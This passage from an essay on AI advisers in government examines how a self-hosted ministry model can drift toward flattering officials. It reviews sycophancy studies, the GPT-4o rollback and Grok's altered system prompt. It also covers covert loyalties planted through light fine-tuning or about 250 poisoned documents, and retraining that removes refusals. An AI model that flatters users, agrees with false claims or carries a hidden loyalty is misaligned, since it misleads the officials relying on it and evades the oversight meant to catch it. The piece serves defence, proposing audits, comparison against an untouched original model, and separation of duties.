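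The exceptions matter for the ministry. Chatbot Arena, one of the three collections, records votes by members of the public. When the user had made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third collection, designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who shares the mistake will rate the correction lower. Nobody has tested this directly, and the collections differ in other ways. But the ministry's buttons would create this situation, because the official who believes in the $2 billion would also rate the memo that disputes it.

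OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began restoring the old version three days after the release was complete.

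### Politeness, grading rules and profiles

Training a model to sound warmer can have the same effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained four open-weight models and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

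Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost some general knowledge. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Three of them also went through the same training with terse, neutral replies instead, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The ministry's memos are less emotional than the conversations in this study, but a ministry that trains its model to write more courteously should still check whether the model corrects officials as often as before.

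To save staff time, some operators will have a second model grade the adviser's answers against written rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such rules for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning agreement. The rules for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 values. On average, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained on rules that favoured a value, and in 36.9% when the rules favoured its opposite. The gap widened as training continued. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect.

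Background information about the user can make a model more agreeable without any training. In the same study, 14 models, both hosted and open-weight, received a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. The users were invented, so the figures don't predict how often this happens in practice. Still, an aide who adds a line to the system prompt saying that the minister has championed the digital tax for years and dislikes hedging would be giving the model both a profile of the user and a sign that the user is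 closed to disagreement.

### A leader who wants a loyal adviser

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar) points out that even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over their work, a leader could make the systems loyal to one person. The paper is about seizing power with systems far more capable than today's, but a minister could already do something similar on a small scale if a model now writes the memos, including the objections a ministry economist used to add.

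A minister could cheaply make the memos play down the cost of the digital tax, using perhaps a few hundred example memos and a light fine-tune. Thomson Reuters found that changing a large model's political answers takes little computing. The change could also be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave on particular prompts, whatever the model's size. The aide who prepares the ministry's training text could add that many without anyone noticing.

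Giving a model a slanted instruction is even easier. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that bypassed its review process. Members of the public noticed the same day because Grok was answering them on X. In a ministry, the only people who see the model's answers might be officials who work for the person who ordered the change.

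Later writing on secret loyalties mostly assumes that the culprit is inside the developer. The defences Banerjee suggests for companies, such as monitoring staff messages, fail if the culprit is a minister who controls the monitoring. The minister would know about the loyalty, but the cabinet, parliament and most of the ministry's staff would not. Checking one model against others still works as long as the minister does not control all of them.

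### What goes when the developer does

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of a closed model can check who their customers are, watch for misuse, enforce their usage rules and withdraw a faulty version, but can't do these things for copies that other people run. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers combine trained refusals, filters and monitoring so that one layer may catch what another misses. An operator that self-hosts keeps only the trained refusals unless it builds the other layers itself, and it can remove the refusals with further training.

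Suppose a ministry official asks the adviser to search tax records for anything damaging about a journalist. A model hosted by its developer might refuse, or the developer's filter might block the request. If the official kept trying, the developer might notice the pattern and close the account. A model running on the ministry's own machines might still refuse, but nobody outside the ministry would see the request, and someone with permission to retrain the model could train it to comply.

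A self-hosting operator loses the developer's monitoring, but that loss is modest for ordinary policy work. The monitoring mostly covers dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and nobody at the developer checks whether a memo flatters the minister. A closed model on an isolated network may also lack outside monitoring. For example, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could restore to an earlier version, with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which it cannot recall. An operator running a pinned copy of an open-weight model would not have received an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But if the operator's own tuning caused the same fault, the only people likely to notice would be the officials who had rated the flattering answers highly.

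### Whether a developer should have a veto

Many people would not mind losing the developer's veto. An elected government answers to voters and courts, while the company that wrote the model's rules answers to its owners and perhaps to a foreign state. The Pentagon made a version of this argument against Anthropic. The argument is even stronger for the finance ministry, because a developer that would have to pay the digital tax should not decide what help the ministry gets in designing it.

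Hosted models also flatter users. Cheng and colleagues tested four closed and seven open-weight models on requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to fix this because flattery keeps users coming back. A ministry earns nothing from repeat visits, so in this respect it has more reason than a company to train its model to be candid.

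Self-hosting therefore changes who can correct the problem, though it doesn't create it, and it may make the flattery more convincing. In one of the experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. A minister who has paid for an independent adviser is likely to see it as objective.

The argument against a private veto is persuasive, but it supports giving an accountable body, such as a court or a national audit office, the power to refuse, rather than leaving the minister in full control of the adviser.

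### Keeping the adviser honest

The ministry can prevent much of the accidental damage by changing who rates the answers. Economists who did not ask the question could rate them, using past cases whose true revenue is now known. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the example of the $2 billion tax, a penalty of 0.405 would exactly cancel the gap and hold agreement at 30%. But someone has to know that the claim is false, and a program has to recognise agreement reliably. They derived the penalty without testing its effect on a model's other abilities, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

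Keeping an untouched copy of the original model helps guard against both accidental and deliberate changes, because the ministry can test the tuned model against it. Research offers good support for this comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tested each retrained model against its original and found the harm, which standard tests had mostly missed. The ministry could write 200 requests that each contain a planted error. Suppose the original corrects 140 of them and the tuned model corrects 112. The drop is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 23, which is reason enough not to put the tuned model into service.

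The untouched copy can also give a second opinion on real decisions. Staff would put the question to it in neutral wording, without the minister's profile, and attach its answer to the memo whenever the two models' answers differ. With low-rank fine-tuning this needs no extra chips, because the ministry can switch off its additions and ask again. If the ministry has fully retrained the model, running the original takes a second set of machines, or time on the first set at night. The original still has its developer's slant and some sycophancy, so the comparison reveals only the effects of the ministry's changes. No government appears to have published a trial of this on working papers.

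The ministry can also separate the people who use the model from those who can change it. For example, one office could prepare the training while a national computing centre holds the weights and loads only files that the audit office has approved. The Pentagon and Anthropic had such a division, since neither could both train Claude and install it. A government that does both jobs for its own adviser has to create the division deliberately, and published examples of this are hard to find. The system prompt and any user profiles need the same protection as the weights. The arrangement fails if one minister can give orders to all three offices.

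Logs are easier to introduce. The ministry already needs a signed record of each update, and it can add the training examples, the names of the people who rated them, and the system prompt. After the South Africa incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts and promised that employees could no longer change them without review. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the April update had too little detail about what had changed. A log helps only if someone outside the minister's office holds a copy and reads it, and even then that person may discover a change only after the minister has acted on the advice.

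Outside auditors would have an advantage over anyone examining a freshly downloaded model, because the ministry can give them the model's files from before and after the ministry trained it. They should also ask for the training examples, since auditors who could only question a model have missed loyalties planted in it. Researchers have tried such audits on models they altered for the purpose, but apparently not on a government's own adviser. The auditors should also bring their own monitoring software, because a minister who can have the adviser retrained can probably have the ministry's filters retrained.
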